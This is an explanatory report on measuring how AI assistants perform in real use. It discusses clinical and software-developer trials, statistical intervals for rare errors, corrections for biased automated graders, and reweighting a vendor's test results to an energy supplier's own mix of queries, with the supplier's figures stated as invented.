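*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of language model assistance at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then independently examined and treated the same patient, and afterwards assessed the health worker's two plans without knowing which was the revised one. Academic physicians who had never met the patients assessed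 some of the same plans from the written notes.

Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and overwhelmingly said the comments were helpful. The academic reviewers preferred the revised plans, but the physicians who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement. The evidence from laboratory tests was mixed. The comments led health workers to drop malaria tests that would have been negative, but also to add tests for anaemia and urinary infections that were negative.

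The study covered 660 visits, 491 of them with properly randomised assessments, and has not been peer reviewed. The health workers' plans never took effect, which protected patients but may have changed how carefully the workers wrote them. Many patients were also more complicated than those the workers usually treat. Even so, the two groups of physicians judged the same kind of plan, and the group with more information was less impressed. An organisation should therefore give its reviewers more than the text of an exchange. The supplier's advisers need the customer's account, and for a few cases they should phone the customer to ask what she had been trying to find out.

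Customers' reactions can mislead too. In the first Penda study, 7.9% of patients who had received inappropriate medicines later sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Patients seem to have been content when they got the medicines they expected. If the assistant wrongly tells a customer that she owes nothing, she will probably be content too, and she won't call back until the next bill arrives.

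### Developers' time and developers' output

Some studies of software work count outputs such as lines of code or finished changes. Those counts can rise without any gain, because a tool may write longer code for the same function, or developers may split a job into smaller pieces. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided this by fixing the tasks first. For METR, 16 experienced developers listed 246 real tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the developer could use AI. They measured:

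S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

After adjustment for how difficult the developers expected each task to be, S was 0.19, which is the 19% slowdown mentioned earlier. The developers had predicted that AI would save 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed that it had saved 20%. Economists and machine-learning experts predicted savings of 39% and 38%. Screen recordings show that, with AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the tools, waiting for them and reviewing their output. They also wrote 47% more lines of code per hour of expected work, so a manager who counted lines would have reported a large gain.

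The result applies to people who used early-2025 tools on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. In August 2025, METR began repeating the study with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (95% interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Neither result rules out a slowdown.

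METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low, mainly because the developers and tasks with the most to gain from AI were the most likely to be missing. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks that they did not want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several AI agents at once found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

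Faster individual work may create problems for the rest of a team. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from Faros AI, an analytics company, on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual gains persisted in May 2026, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change had grown several times faster than those gains. The data come from ordinary work and have no randomised control group, so other changes in those teams may explain part of the growth. The review also says that METR's follow-up left the estimate for its original developers essentially unchanged, but METR's own figures moved from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup, so anyone who wants to rely on the Faros figures should check the original data.

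The pattern is plausible for the supplier, though the size of the effect is uncertain. If the assistant doubles the number of drafts but advisers still need four minutes to check each one, the queue moves from writing to checking. The supplier should measure the time from a customer's first message until the query is settled, including any later correction.

### Bringing panels of users into the test

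Few organisations can run a trial like Penda's before they buy. FRAME's planned testing sandbox would put people into the test at an earlier stage. Schwartz and Waters describe two parallel streams:

- Recruited panellists carry out realistic tasks with a commercial AI system, use it however they like, and report what happened. The sandbox also logs whether they ignored the system, overrode its advice or went back to their old way of working.
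- Software puts the same tasks to the system in scripted conversations, to show how it performs under controlled conditions.

People and a language model then score both streams with the same scoring guides. If the scripted conversations go well but the panellists struggle, the problem probably lies in how people ask, understand or act, and the logs may show where. This is better than comparing a benchmark score with a pilot result, because the tasks stay the same.

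A metrics hub would turn the results into six groups of indicators: use of the system, patterns of work, performance for different groups, signs of risk, value to the organisation, and wider social effects. The supplier would be most interested in the extra work some customers must do to get the same result as others. Schwartz and Waters leave the formulas for later, and their paper contains plans but no sandbox results. Panellists would also work on stand-in tasks, partly to protect them from harm, so a panellist playing a customer in debt would have no reason to feel the shame or panic that might make a real customer stop reading.

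NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) has got further. Its pilot, described earlier, scored seven applications in model tests, red-teaming and field tests. The meal planner looked riskier in the model test than in the field test, while the television application looked safer. But the testers did different things in each kind of test, so the results do not show how much of the difference came from the users. ARIA also has not yet shown that its results predict how a product performs after an organisation adopts it.

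Simulated users would be cheaper than panels. FRAME plans to build them from records of what its panellists do, and Mondal and Bhardwaj propose simulators that reflect a particular kind of user and setting. Nubank's simulated customers wrote far more than its real ones, which is a reason for caution. People in Bean's study ran into trouble partly because they gave too little information, and a talkative simulated user doesn't reproduce that behaviour. The supplier could use simulated customers to find crude faults, but it needs to watch some real people first to know what to simulate.

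The supplier could run a small version of the paired test. It could write ten fictional accounts, put each one to the assistant with all the facts stated, and then give the accounts to a few dozen people who have struggled with bills. A debt charity might help to recruit them. Half would ask the assistant what help is available and half would ask an adviser. The supplier would record whether each person mentioned the facts that decide the answer, what they believed afterwards and what they would do next. The sample would be too small to establish an error rate, but the supplier would notice if half the people left out the same fact.

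### Slow trials and superseded models

A common and partly valid objection to trials with people is that the models are out of date by the time the results are published. Agweyu's trial enrolled its last patient in July 2025 and appeared in June 2026, and both Penda studies used GPT-4o, which far more capable models have since replaced. METR's estimate for its original developers changed from a 19% slowdown to a probable speedup in less than a year, so the 19% figure is too out of date to use in a business case today.

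Much of the delay comes from recruitment, analysis and publication, though, and an organisation that needs the result only for its own decision can skip some of this. Penda's main comparison took seven weeks. A staged release would let the supplier compare customers who use the assistant with those who don't, in about the same time.

Findings about how people use a system can last longer than measurements of its effect, which depend heavily on the model. A newer model cannot make a clinician act on an alert that arrives after the patient has left the room. Developers' mistaken belief that they were working faster is a reason to time the work with any tool, and METR still treats their reports of very large gains with caution. But findings about use can also become outdated, because a newer assistant may ask for a missing fact instead of waiting for the customer to mention it, and people get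 better at using tools with experience.

METR's difficulties suggest that an organisation that wants to know what an AI system adds should measure its current way of working before introducing the system. Once staff depend on a tool, they may refuse to work without it or may keep the tasks best suited to it out of the study.

### Separating the model from the way people use it

When a trial disappoints, managers have to choose between changing the model, changing how people work with it, and giving up. They cannot tell which to do from the trial's overall result, because it combines the effects of the model, the interface, the users and the workplace. More specific comparisons can help them decide.

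| Comparison | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The system alone, and people using it on the same tasks | People are losing something in how they ask, read or act |
| Two models behind the same interface, with similar users | The model matters |
| The same configuration before and after staff training | The training matters, if nothing else has changed |
| Different groups of users with the same configuration | Some users need a different design or more help |

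Abaluck and colleagues examined the causes of their result in the most detail. The language model made an average of 3.75 recommendations per patient. Each was about as likely to move the health worker's tests and prescriptions away from the physician's as towards them, so the advice itself was at fault. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, so their review did little to filter out bad advice. The researchers also gave the model the symptoms that the physician had recorded. Its comments improved, but closed only a small part of the gap between the health workers' plans and the physicians'. Missing information was therefore a minor cause in Kano, although it was one of the main problems for the public in Bean's study.

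METR's first study also points to both sources. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. A more reliable model would reduce that work. Developers also said the tools lacked unwritten knowledge about their projects. Whether a model has that knowledge depends on what people and documents can pass on to it. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five, but they warn that the evidence for each is only suggestive.

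The health workers in Kano are a warning for the supplier, which may have the assistant draft replies for staff to check. No serious error reached a customer in its pilot, but that could be because the assistant made few errors or because the advisers caught them. Scoring the original drafts would show which. The supplier can also put known errors, such as a wrong balance or a missing support scheme, in drafts for a training exercise and count how many the advisers catch. If they miss many, a better model would give them fewer errors to catch, but the supplier should not rely on staff review until the advisers have more time, better account information on screen or a shorter list of things to check.

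## Sampling error, rare failures and unreliable graders

If the energy supplier plants 20 known errors in draft replies and its advisers catch 16, its best estimate is that they catch 80%. With so few errors, though, any true figure from about 58% to 92% would fit the result. This uncertainty comes from sampling error, the difference between a test result and the true rate that arises because a test covers only some of the possible cases. The supplier's tests of its billing assistant have the same limitation. (All the supplier's figures are invented.)

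### What 12 errors in 600 replies can show

The replay found 12 serious errors in 600 replies, or 2%. A 95% confidence interval puts a range around this result. If the supplier repeated the replay many times with fresh queries and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

The textbook interval for an observed rate p̂ in n replies is:

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

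The square root is the standard error, which measures how far results typically fall from the true rate. For the replay, the formula gives 0.9% to 3.1%. The formula works well for tests with thousands of questions but poorly for small ones. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked it on simulated tests whose true rates they knew. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. When a system makes no errors, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies certainty.

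Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval instead, or a Bayesian one. The Wilson interval contains every true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from p itself:

|p̂ − p| ≤ z √(p(1 − p)/n), where z = 1.96

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

p = [p̂ + z²/2n ± z √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

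For the replay, the interval is (0.02320 ± 0.01165)/1.0064, or 1.15% to 3.46%. The table shows it as 1.2% to 3.5%, and the intervals for each type of query use the same formula.

| Replay queries | Serious errors | 95% interval | Serious errors this would mean each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 12 in 600 | 1.2% to 3.5% | 460 to 1,390 |
| Routine | 2 in 480 | 0.1% to 1.5% | 40 to 480 |
| Hardship | 10 in 120 | 4.6% to 14.7% | 370 to 1,170 |

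The hardship result is the least precise of the three, but it is precise enough to settle the supplier's question, because even the lower end of its interval is well above the 1% limit. A larger test of the same configuration would therefore waste advisers' time. The routine result is less conclusive, because 40 serious errors a month might lead to a different decision than 480.

### What a clean test can show

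In the pilot, none of the 300 replies that reached customers contained a serious error. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent replies is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the pilot, the bound is 3/300, or 1%, so finding no serious errors is compatible with up to 400 serious errors among 40,000 queries a month. The bound applies only to replies that staff have checked.

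The same rule shows why small tests cannot rule out rare failures. To show with 95% confidence that a failure affects fewer than 1 reply in 10,000, the supplier would need about 30,000 independent replies with no failures. A test that allowed one failure would need about 47,000.

A good assistant can also fail a test because the test is too small. Suppose the supplier wants 95% confidence that serious errors occur in no more than 1% of hardship queries, and a new version makes them in 0.5%.

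| Hardship queries in the test | Most errors allowed | Chance that the new version passes |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 44% |
| 2,000 | 12 | 79% |

With 300 queries, the supplier would probably reject an assistant that meets its limit. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends this kind of calculation, known as power analysis, before running a test. The supplier receives 8,000 hardship queries a month, so it has enough past queries for the largest test, but its advisers would have to score 2,000 replies.

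### Related questions and repeated runs

The calculations so far assume that replies are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in another more likely. Past queries often break this assumption. A customer may write three times about the same bill, and if the assistant misreads her tariff once, it will probably misread it again.

Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error, in which a cluster is a group of related questions:

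SE_clustered = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)]

SE is the ordinary standard error, s_ic is the score on question i in cluster c, and s̄ is the average score. The triple sum covers every pair of replies in the same cluster. Two errors in one cluster add a large positive amount, so the clustered standard error is larger when errors fall in the same clusters.

Suppose the 600 replay queries came from 200 customers who each wrote three times, and all 12 errors affected just four of them. The standard error would rise from 0.57 to 0.99 percentage points. The replay would then be only as precise as a test of 200 independent queries, and its interval would widen to about 0.8% to 5.0%.

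The effect of clustering varies between benchmarks. Miller found that the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks 9,622 questions about 588 passages of text. The ratio was 1.88 on a set of 250 maths questions, each asked in ten languages, but only 1.10 on another reading test.

Repeated runs of the same question also add less than new questions do. If a tester asks each of n questions K times and averages the scores, the variance (the square of the standard error) of the overall result is:

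[Var(x) + E(σ²)/K] / n

Var(x) measures how much the questions differ in difficulty, and E(σ²) measures how much the system's answers to the same question vary from run to run. Repeating questions reduces only E(σ²). In Miller's example, where the system's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, asking each question twice cuts the variance of the average score by a third, while doubling the number of questions halves it. No number of repeats can cut the variance by more than two thirds.

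The supplier should therefore record which customer and tariff each test query came from, and prefer 600 different customers to 100 customers tested six times each. The Python library *evalci* (2026) can calculate the statistics from a table of test items, allowing for repeated answers to the same item. Software cannot make up for having very few clusters, however. Bowyer and colleagues found that even clustered standard errors gave unreliable intervals in small simulated tests, and they recommend Bayesian methods for such cases.

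### Accuracy on a fixed test and on the wider population

If the supplier ran its 600 replay queries a thousand times each, it would know the assistant's error rate on those queries almost exactly. It would still be unsure about next month's queries. In NIST's guidance on this problem, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, argue for making the statistical assumptions behind a score explicit. NIST's *New Report*, a web page that introduces the guidance, defines two measures:

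- benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the test
- generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions.

The interval for generalised accuracy is wider than the interval for fixed-test accuracy because it allows for another set of questions being easier or harder. Two systems can therefore differ significantly on a fixed test while the evidence that they differ on the wider population of questions remains weak. Fixed-test accuracy is the right measure for the supplier's regression set, but a decision to release the assistant depends on generalised accuracy. Generalised accuracy still covers only questions similar to those in the test.

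NIST also demonstrates a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), which estimates each system's ability and each question's difficulty. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the system's ability minus the question's difficulty. NIST applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks and found that it often gave narrower intervals, but it requires more assumptions.

The statistical model also separates differences between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% on both a set of word problems about tables and a set of logic puzzles. Their success varied more between table problems than between logic puzzles, but they were more consistent on each individual table problem. If the supplier's assistant is like this and fails some queries almost every time, staff can look for the tariff or rule that causes the failures. If it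 answers the same query correctly one day and wrongly the next, there is no such group of queries for staff to remove.

### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

A test that is too small to show a rare failure may still contain signs of it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, look for those signs in each query's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the fault. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually look safe in a test that asks it once. The method has four steps:

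1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each test query, by asking it many times or by using the probabilities that the model assigns to particular words.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
4. Set S(ψ) to 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and solve for ψ. Converting it back to a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest query.

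The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample. In an invented example, the riskiest 1 in 100 queries have elicitation probabilities of at least 0.1%, and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have probabilities of at least 1%. Extending the line through those two points gives a forecast of about 4.6% for the riskiest 1 in 10,000 and 13% for the riskiest 1 in 100,000.

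Most of the tests concerned requests for dangerous chemical or biological information. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the worst result from 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Of the misuse forecasts that went from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten. Some forecasts missed by far more, and the average error across all settings was about 50-fold on a logarithmic scale. The method is reasonable for deciding what to investigate further, but too rough to show that a system meets a strict limit.

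It also assumes that the test queries and later queries come from the same population, and that ten queries are enough to show the trend among the riskiest. The researchers did not test what happens when users' questions change or when attackers adapt to the model's replies. Their largest extrapolation was by a factor of 1,000, and the models they used are now old.

Small probabilities matter when there are many queries. If each of the supplier's 40,000 monthly queries had a 1 in 100,000 chance of revealing another customer's address, the chance of at least one such reply in a month would be 33%. To look for such faults, the supplier could run each of its 600 replay queries 100 times. That would produce 60,000 replies, far too many for advisers to read, so the supplier would need an automated grader.

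### Errors made by the grader

An automated grader can miss errors and flag good replies. Suppose the supplier's grader catches 80% of serious errors and wrongly flags 1% of good replies, and that it scores 10,000 replies, 2% of which contain serious errors.

| | Replies | Flagged by the grader |
|---|---|---|
| Serious errors | 200 | 160 |
| Good replies | 9,800 | 98 |
| Total | 10,000 | 258 |

The grader's flags give an error rate of 2.58%, when the true rate is 2%. Of its 258 flags, 98 (38%) are false. The standard confidence interval around 2.58% runs from about 2.3% to 2.9%, which excludes the true rate, and a larger sample would not correct the bias. If the assistant made no errors, the grader would still flag about 1% of its replies.

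The supplier can remove this bias if it knows how often the grader makes each kind of mistake. Sensitivity is the share of errors that the grader catches, here 0.80, and specificity is the share of good replies that it passes, here 0.99. The flagged rate f depends on the true error rate θ as follows:

f = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives in the same way for language models:

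θ = (f + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.0258 − 0.01) / 0.79 = 0.02

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula to estimate the share of correct replies, so its "sensitivity" is the share of correct replies that the grader passes. Anyone who copies the formula needs to check whether "sensitivity" refers to correct or incorrect replies.

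When errors are rare, the estimated error rate depends heavily on how often the grader wrongly flags good replies. If it wrongly flags 1.5% of them instead of 1%, the same 258 flags imply a true error rate of about 1.4%; if it wrongly flags 0.5%, they imply 2.6%. A grader that looks accurate may be inadequate for this task. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of comments on scientific papers were similar, and measured a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968 on 164 labelled pairs. If a grader had those rates on the supplier's 10,000 replies, about 64% of its flags would be false.

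### Correcting a large automated sample with a small human one

The supplier does not know its grader's error rates, so advisers have to score some replies themselves. Prediction-powered inference combines their scores with the grader's. Suppose the grader scores 10,000 replies and flags 2.58% as serious errors. The advisers and the grader then both score another 1,000 replies, chosen at random from the same month. The advisers find 20 serious errors (2.0%), while the grader flags 26 replies (2.6%), of which 16 are serious errors and 10 are good. The grader's rate on this sample is 0.6 percentage points too high, so the supplier subtracts 0.6 points from 2.58% and estimates a serious error rate of 1.98%.

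Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, describes a refinement called PPI++:

estimate = h + λ(g_large − g_small)

Here h is the error rate that humans find in the small sample, and g_large and g_small are the error rates that the grader finds in the large and small samples. The weight λ controls how much the grader's scores count. When λ is 0, the grader's scores are not used, and when λ is 1, the formula gives the simple subtraction above. The analyst chooses the value that makes the estimate most precise, which here is about 0.56.

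| Method | Estimated error rate | Approximate 95% margin, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone, 10,000 replies | 2.58% | ±0.31, around a biased figure |
| Advisers alone, 1,000 replies | 2.00% | ±0.87 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 1.97% | ±0.98 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.98% | ±0.80 |
| PPI++ | 1.99% | ±0.65 |

Without the grader, advisers would have to score about 1,800 replies instead of 1,000 to match the precision of PPI++. The Rogan–Gladen correction is slightly less precise than using the advisers' scores alone, because it adds uncertainty about the grader's error rates. Lee and colleagues show that this correction helps most when about half the replies are correct and the grader is accurate. When they tested seven graders on people's preferences between chatbots, human scoring alone was more precise than the correction with any of them. If errors are rare and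 the grader is mediocre, an organisation may do better without the grader.

### When a correction fails

Prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average mistake is the same in both samples, which random selection from the same replies ensures. The Rogan–Gladen correction instead assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, so it still works if errors in the replies become more or less common. The supplier could therefore reuse old scores after a month with unusually few errors, but probably not after the vendor changes the model, because a new writing style may cause the grader to miss errors it used to catch.

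Fiedler shows that using a single set of human scores to correct a grader's results for two models can make the comparison misleading. He measures a grader's quality by J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. J is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. On biology questions, one grader had a J of 0.38 for one model's answers but only 0.09 for another's. In one comparison corrected with shared scores, the result favoured the wrong model with high confidence. If the supplier compares two assistants, advisers should score a sample of replies from each.

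Figures for agreement between graders and experts cannot replace these checks. Patel and colleagues cite an agreement of 0.61 for an automated grader, against 0.74 to 0.82 between human experts, and conclude that the grader is the weaker rater. These are values of Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. They come from *PHMForge* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for industrial maintenance. Two experts and the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.0, rated 30 test scenarios for realism, difficulty and the correctness of the reference answer. The grader tended to overrate realism and underrate difficulty, which shows that an automated grader can be a poor substitute for specialists on a question of expert judgement. However, the figures do not show how many faulty replies a grader would miss, because neither the experts nor the grader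 rated a system's replies. The grader is also an old model.

Human scores contain mistakes too, and reviewers' standards may change over time, so two advisers should score some of the same replies independently. The supplier may be able to grade part of the work without a language model. Patel and colleagues describe a checker for AI agents that uses fixed rules to compare each action with a human-written solution. On 450 hand-labelled cases, 99% of the runs it accepted were correct, and it accepted 95% of all correct runs. Similarly, the supplier could use ordinary software to check every balance in a reply against the customer's account, which would leave advisers more time for replies about hardship support.

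## Why evaluations disagree, and how to adjust them to local conditions

The energy supplier has three rates of serious error for one billing assistant: 0.5% from the vendor's test, 2% from the replay and 0% from the pilot. (All the supplier's figures are invented.) Averaging the rates would produce a number that describes no real use of the assistant. The supplier first needs to find out why they differ, and it can find most of the reasons in the test records.

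### Seven checks, in order

| Check | How it can create a conflict | Pilot against replay |
|---|---|---|
| Did both tests count the same event? | One counts faulty replies, the other faulty replies that did harm | The pilot counted errors that reached customers; the replay counted errors in the assistant's replies |
| Did they test the same configuration? | A vendor changes the model or its instructions between tests | The supplier has to compare its records item by item |
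| Did they draw on the same mix of cases? | One test has more difficult cases | The replay was 20% hardship queries; the pilot result has no breakdown |
| Did people review the outputs? | Reviewers remove errors before anyone counts them | Staff checked every pilot reply and no replay reply |
| Do they date from the same period? | Tariffs, customers or rules change | The replay used older queries than the pilot |
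| Were the graders comparable? | One grader is stricter, or counts only the errors it noticed earlier as a reviewer | The same advisers should rescore some replies from both |
| Do the results differ by more than chance? | Small tests vary | See the calculation below |

Chance is the last explanation to check because a statistical test can compare any two numbers, even if they measure different things. If 2% of the pilot's replies had contained serious errors and nobody had reviewed them, the probability of finding none in 300 replies would have been only 0.2%. A team that started with this calculation might conclude that the assistant does better in live work than on past queries, when in fact staff had corrected its mistakes during the pilot.

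The supplier should complete all seven checks even if an early one seems to explain the gap, because two differences can cancel each other out. OpenAI measured the two sources of its forecast errors separately for this reason.

Differences between graders are easy to miss because a grader may be reliable on some tasks and poor on others. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set that the technology company T-Tech built from its staff's and applications' requests to language models. An automated grader that compared pairs of answers had a Cohen's kappa of 0.62 with expert annotators (like Krippendorff's alpha, kappa is 1 for perfect agreement). When the researchers gave each type of task its own scoring method, agreement rose to 0.88 on tasks with a reference answer, such as classification, but only to 0.72 on open-ended tasks.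 Two tests with the same grader could therefore disagree because one has more open-ended tasks.

### Reconciling the pilot and the replay

The pilot counted only the errors left after staff review:

remaining rate = assistant's error rate × (1 − share of errors that staff catch)

If the assistant makes serious errors in 2% of replies and staff catch 70% of them, 0.6% of replies still contain a serious error. The chance that 300 replies contain no serious error after staff checks is (1 − 0.006)³⁰⁰, or about 16%. That would not be unusual, so the pilot and the replay are compatible.

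| Share of errors that staff catch | Errors remaining | Chance of a clean pilot |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 5% |
| 70% | 0.6% | 16% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 55% |

This does not establish that staff catch 70% of errors. A pilot with no errors would be even more likely if they caught 90%, and the mix of cases could also explain the result. If all 300 queries were routine, the replay's routine error rate of 0.42% would give a 29% chance of no errors even if reviewers caught nothing. Scoring the original drafts and checking what the 300 customers asked about would show how much each explanation contributes.

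The supplier therefore does not have to choose between the two figures, but a manager who wants to remove staff review needs the replay's.

### Reweighting the vendor's test

The vendor and the supplier both counted serious errors in unreviewed replies, but they used different mixes of cases. Local adjustment reweights a test result to reflect the organisation's own mix:

local rate = Σ (local share of each type of case × error rate for that type)

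| Type of query | Share of vendor's test | Share of supplier's queries | Vendor's error rate | Contribution to local rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 80% | 0.21% | 0.17 points |
| Hardship | 5% | 20% | 6% | 1.20 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | 0.5% | 1.37% |

The vendor's data therefore imply an error rate of about 1.37% for this supplier, not 0.5%. In a month with 40,000 queries, that is about 550 serious errors instead of 200. Of those 550, 480 would affect customers who asked about hardship support.

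The adjustment also explains most of the conflict with the replay. The original gap of 1.5 percentage points was too large to attribute to chance, but the different mix of cases accounts for 0.87 points, and the remaining 0.63 points are less than one standard error of the difference between the two tests. The supplier has good reason to stop using the headline figure, but no need to accuse the vendor of a flawed test.

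Demographers have used the same arithmetic, which they call standardisation, for more than a century. Survey researchers call it post-stratification, and it has begun to appear in work on language models. *Persona-Augmented Benchmarking* (2025) rewrote benchmark questions in different writing styles and lost some questions because the rewriting failed. It grouped the questions by difficulty and restored each group to its original share of the benchmark, so that the losses would not make the benchmark look easier or harder. The supplier would need a similar correction if its replay had to leave out queries with missing account data and most of those queries came from customers in debt.

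### What the adjusted figure is worth

After adjustment, each of the vendor's 100 hardship questions has a weight of 0.20/0.05 = 4, and each of its 1,900 routine questions has a weight of 0.80/0.95 = 0.84. One more error on a hardship question would add 80 errors a month to the supplier's forecast, while one more on a routine question would add about 17.

The effective sample size expresses this loss of precision. It is the number of independent queries, drawn at random from the supplier's own mix, that would give an equally precise estimate. The calculation starts with the variance of the adjusted rate, where s is the local share of a type, e its error rate and n its number of questions:

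variance = Σ s² × e(1 − e)/n = 0.0000007 (routine) + 0.0000226 (hardship) = 0.0000233

A random sample of N queries with an error rate r has a variance of r(1 − r)/N. Setting the two equal gives:

N = r(1 − r)/variance = 0.0137 × 0.9863/0.0000233 ≈ 580

The adjusted result is about as precise as one from 580 independent observations, slightly fewer than the 600 in the replay. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.7% to 2.7%. Kish's formula, a common shortcut that uses only the weights, would give about 1,360 observations. That is too high here because the formula ignores that results vary far more among hardship questions, where errors are common, than among routine ones.

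The hardship questions account for 97% of the variance, so the supplier should ask the vendor for more of them. Another 100 hardship questions would nearly double the effective sample size, to about 1,130, while another 10,000 routine questions would raise it only to about 595.

Degtiar and Rose (2021), in *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability*, consider good study design the best remedy for results that do not carry over, ahead of any later correction. If the vendor's error rates are about right, the most precise 2,000-question test for this supplier would include about 1,130 questions on hardship. Because these questions are harder and would make up over half the test, the raw average error rate would be far too high, but reweighting would correct it.

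T-Tech's test set also deliberately over-represents uncommon cases. Many of the company's requests came from templates in which only a name or number changed, so a random sample would have contained many near-duplicates. Tsymboi and colleagues made each template's share of the test proportional to the square root of its number of requests. A template with 10,000 requests gets 10 times as many places as one with 100, rather than 100 times as many. This is a sensible way to find varied faults, but an organisation that copies it should record how many real requests each test case represents. Otherwise, it will not be able to use the score to estimate how well the system performs in ordinary use.

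### What must be true for a result to carry over

The supplier's true error rate depends on the error rates its own customers would experience. Local adjustment uses the vendor's rates instead, so its accuracy depends on how closely the two sets of rates match.

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, set out when researchers may carry an experimental result from one population to another. They complain that researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". In their example, a trial in Los Angeles measures the effect of a treatment in each age group, and someone wants to know its effect in New York, where people are older on average. The transport formula is:

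P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

P refers to Los Angeles and P\* to New York, y is the outcome, z is the age group, and do(x) means that the researchers assigned the treatment. The calculation is the same as the supplier's, with age groups in place of types of query.

In *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population*, Steingrimsson, Gatsonis and Dahabreh (2021) apply this reasoning to a model's measured accuracy. They call a characteristic a "prediction error modifier" if the model's errors vary with it. For the billing assistant, one such characteristic is whether a query is about hardship. Their method needs outcomes from the original test but only case characteristics from the new setting, so an organisation without a replay could still adjust a vendor's result by sorting its own past queries into types. The method is valid only under the conditions below.

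#### The test covered every local type

Suppose 5% of the supplier's queries come from customers with prepayment meters, and the vendor tested none of these queries. Reweighting can't fix this, because there is no error rate for them to weight. If the adjusted error rate of 1.37% holds for the other 95%, the overall rate could be anywhere from 1.3% (no errors on prepayment queries) to 6.3% (errors on all of them). The supplier has to test the assistant on those queries or keep it from handling them.

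A test can also contain almost no examples of a type of case, even if the source it draws from includes that type. *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations* (2026) warns that a condition that holds for whole populations does not guarantee adequate overlap in a finite sample. The vendor may have drawn its 100 hardship questions from a source that includes customers who are both in debt and moving house, but picked only one question from such a customer. An error rate based on one question is too unreliable to use, so the supplier should ask how many questions are behind every rate.

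#### No unmeasured difference matters

Reweighting by query type assumes that, within each type, the vendor's cases are as difficult as the local ones. They would be easier if the vendor's hardship questions named the support scheme while the supplier's customers wrote only that they cannot pay. Reweighting would not correct this error, because both count as "hardship queries".

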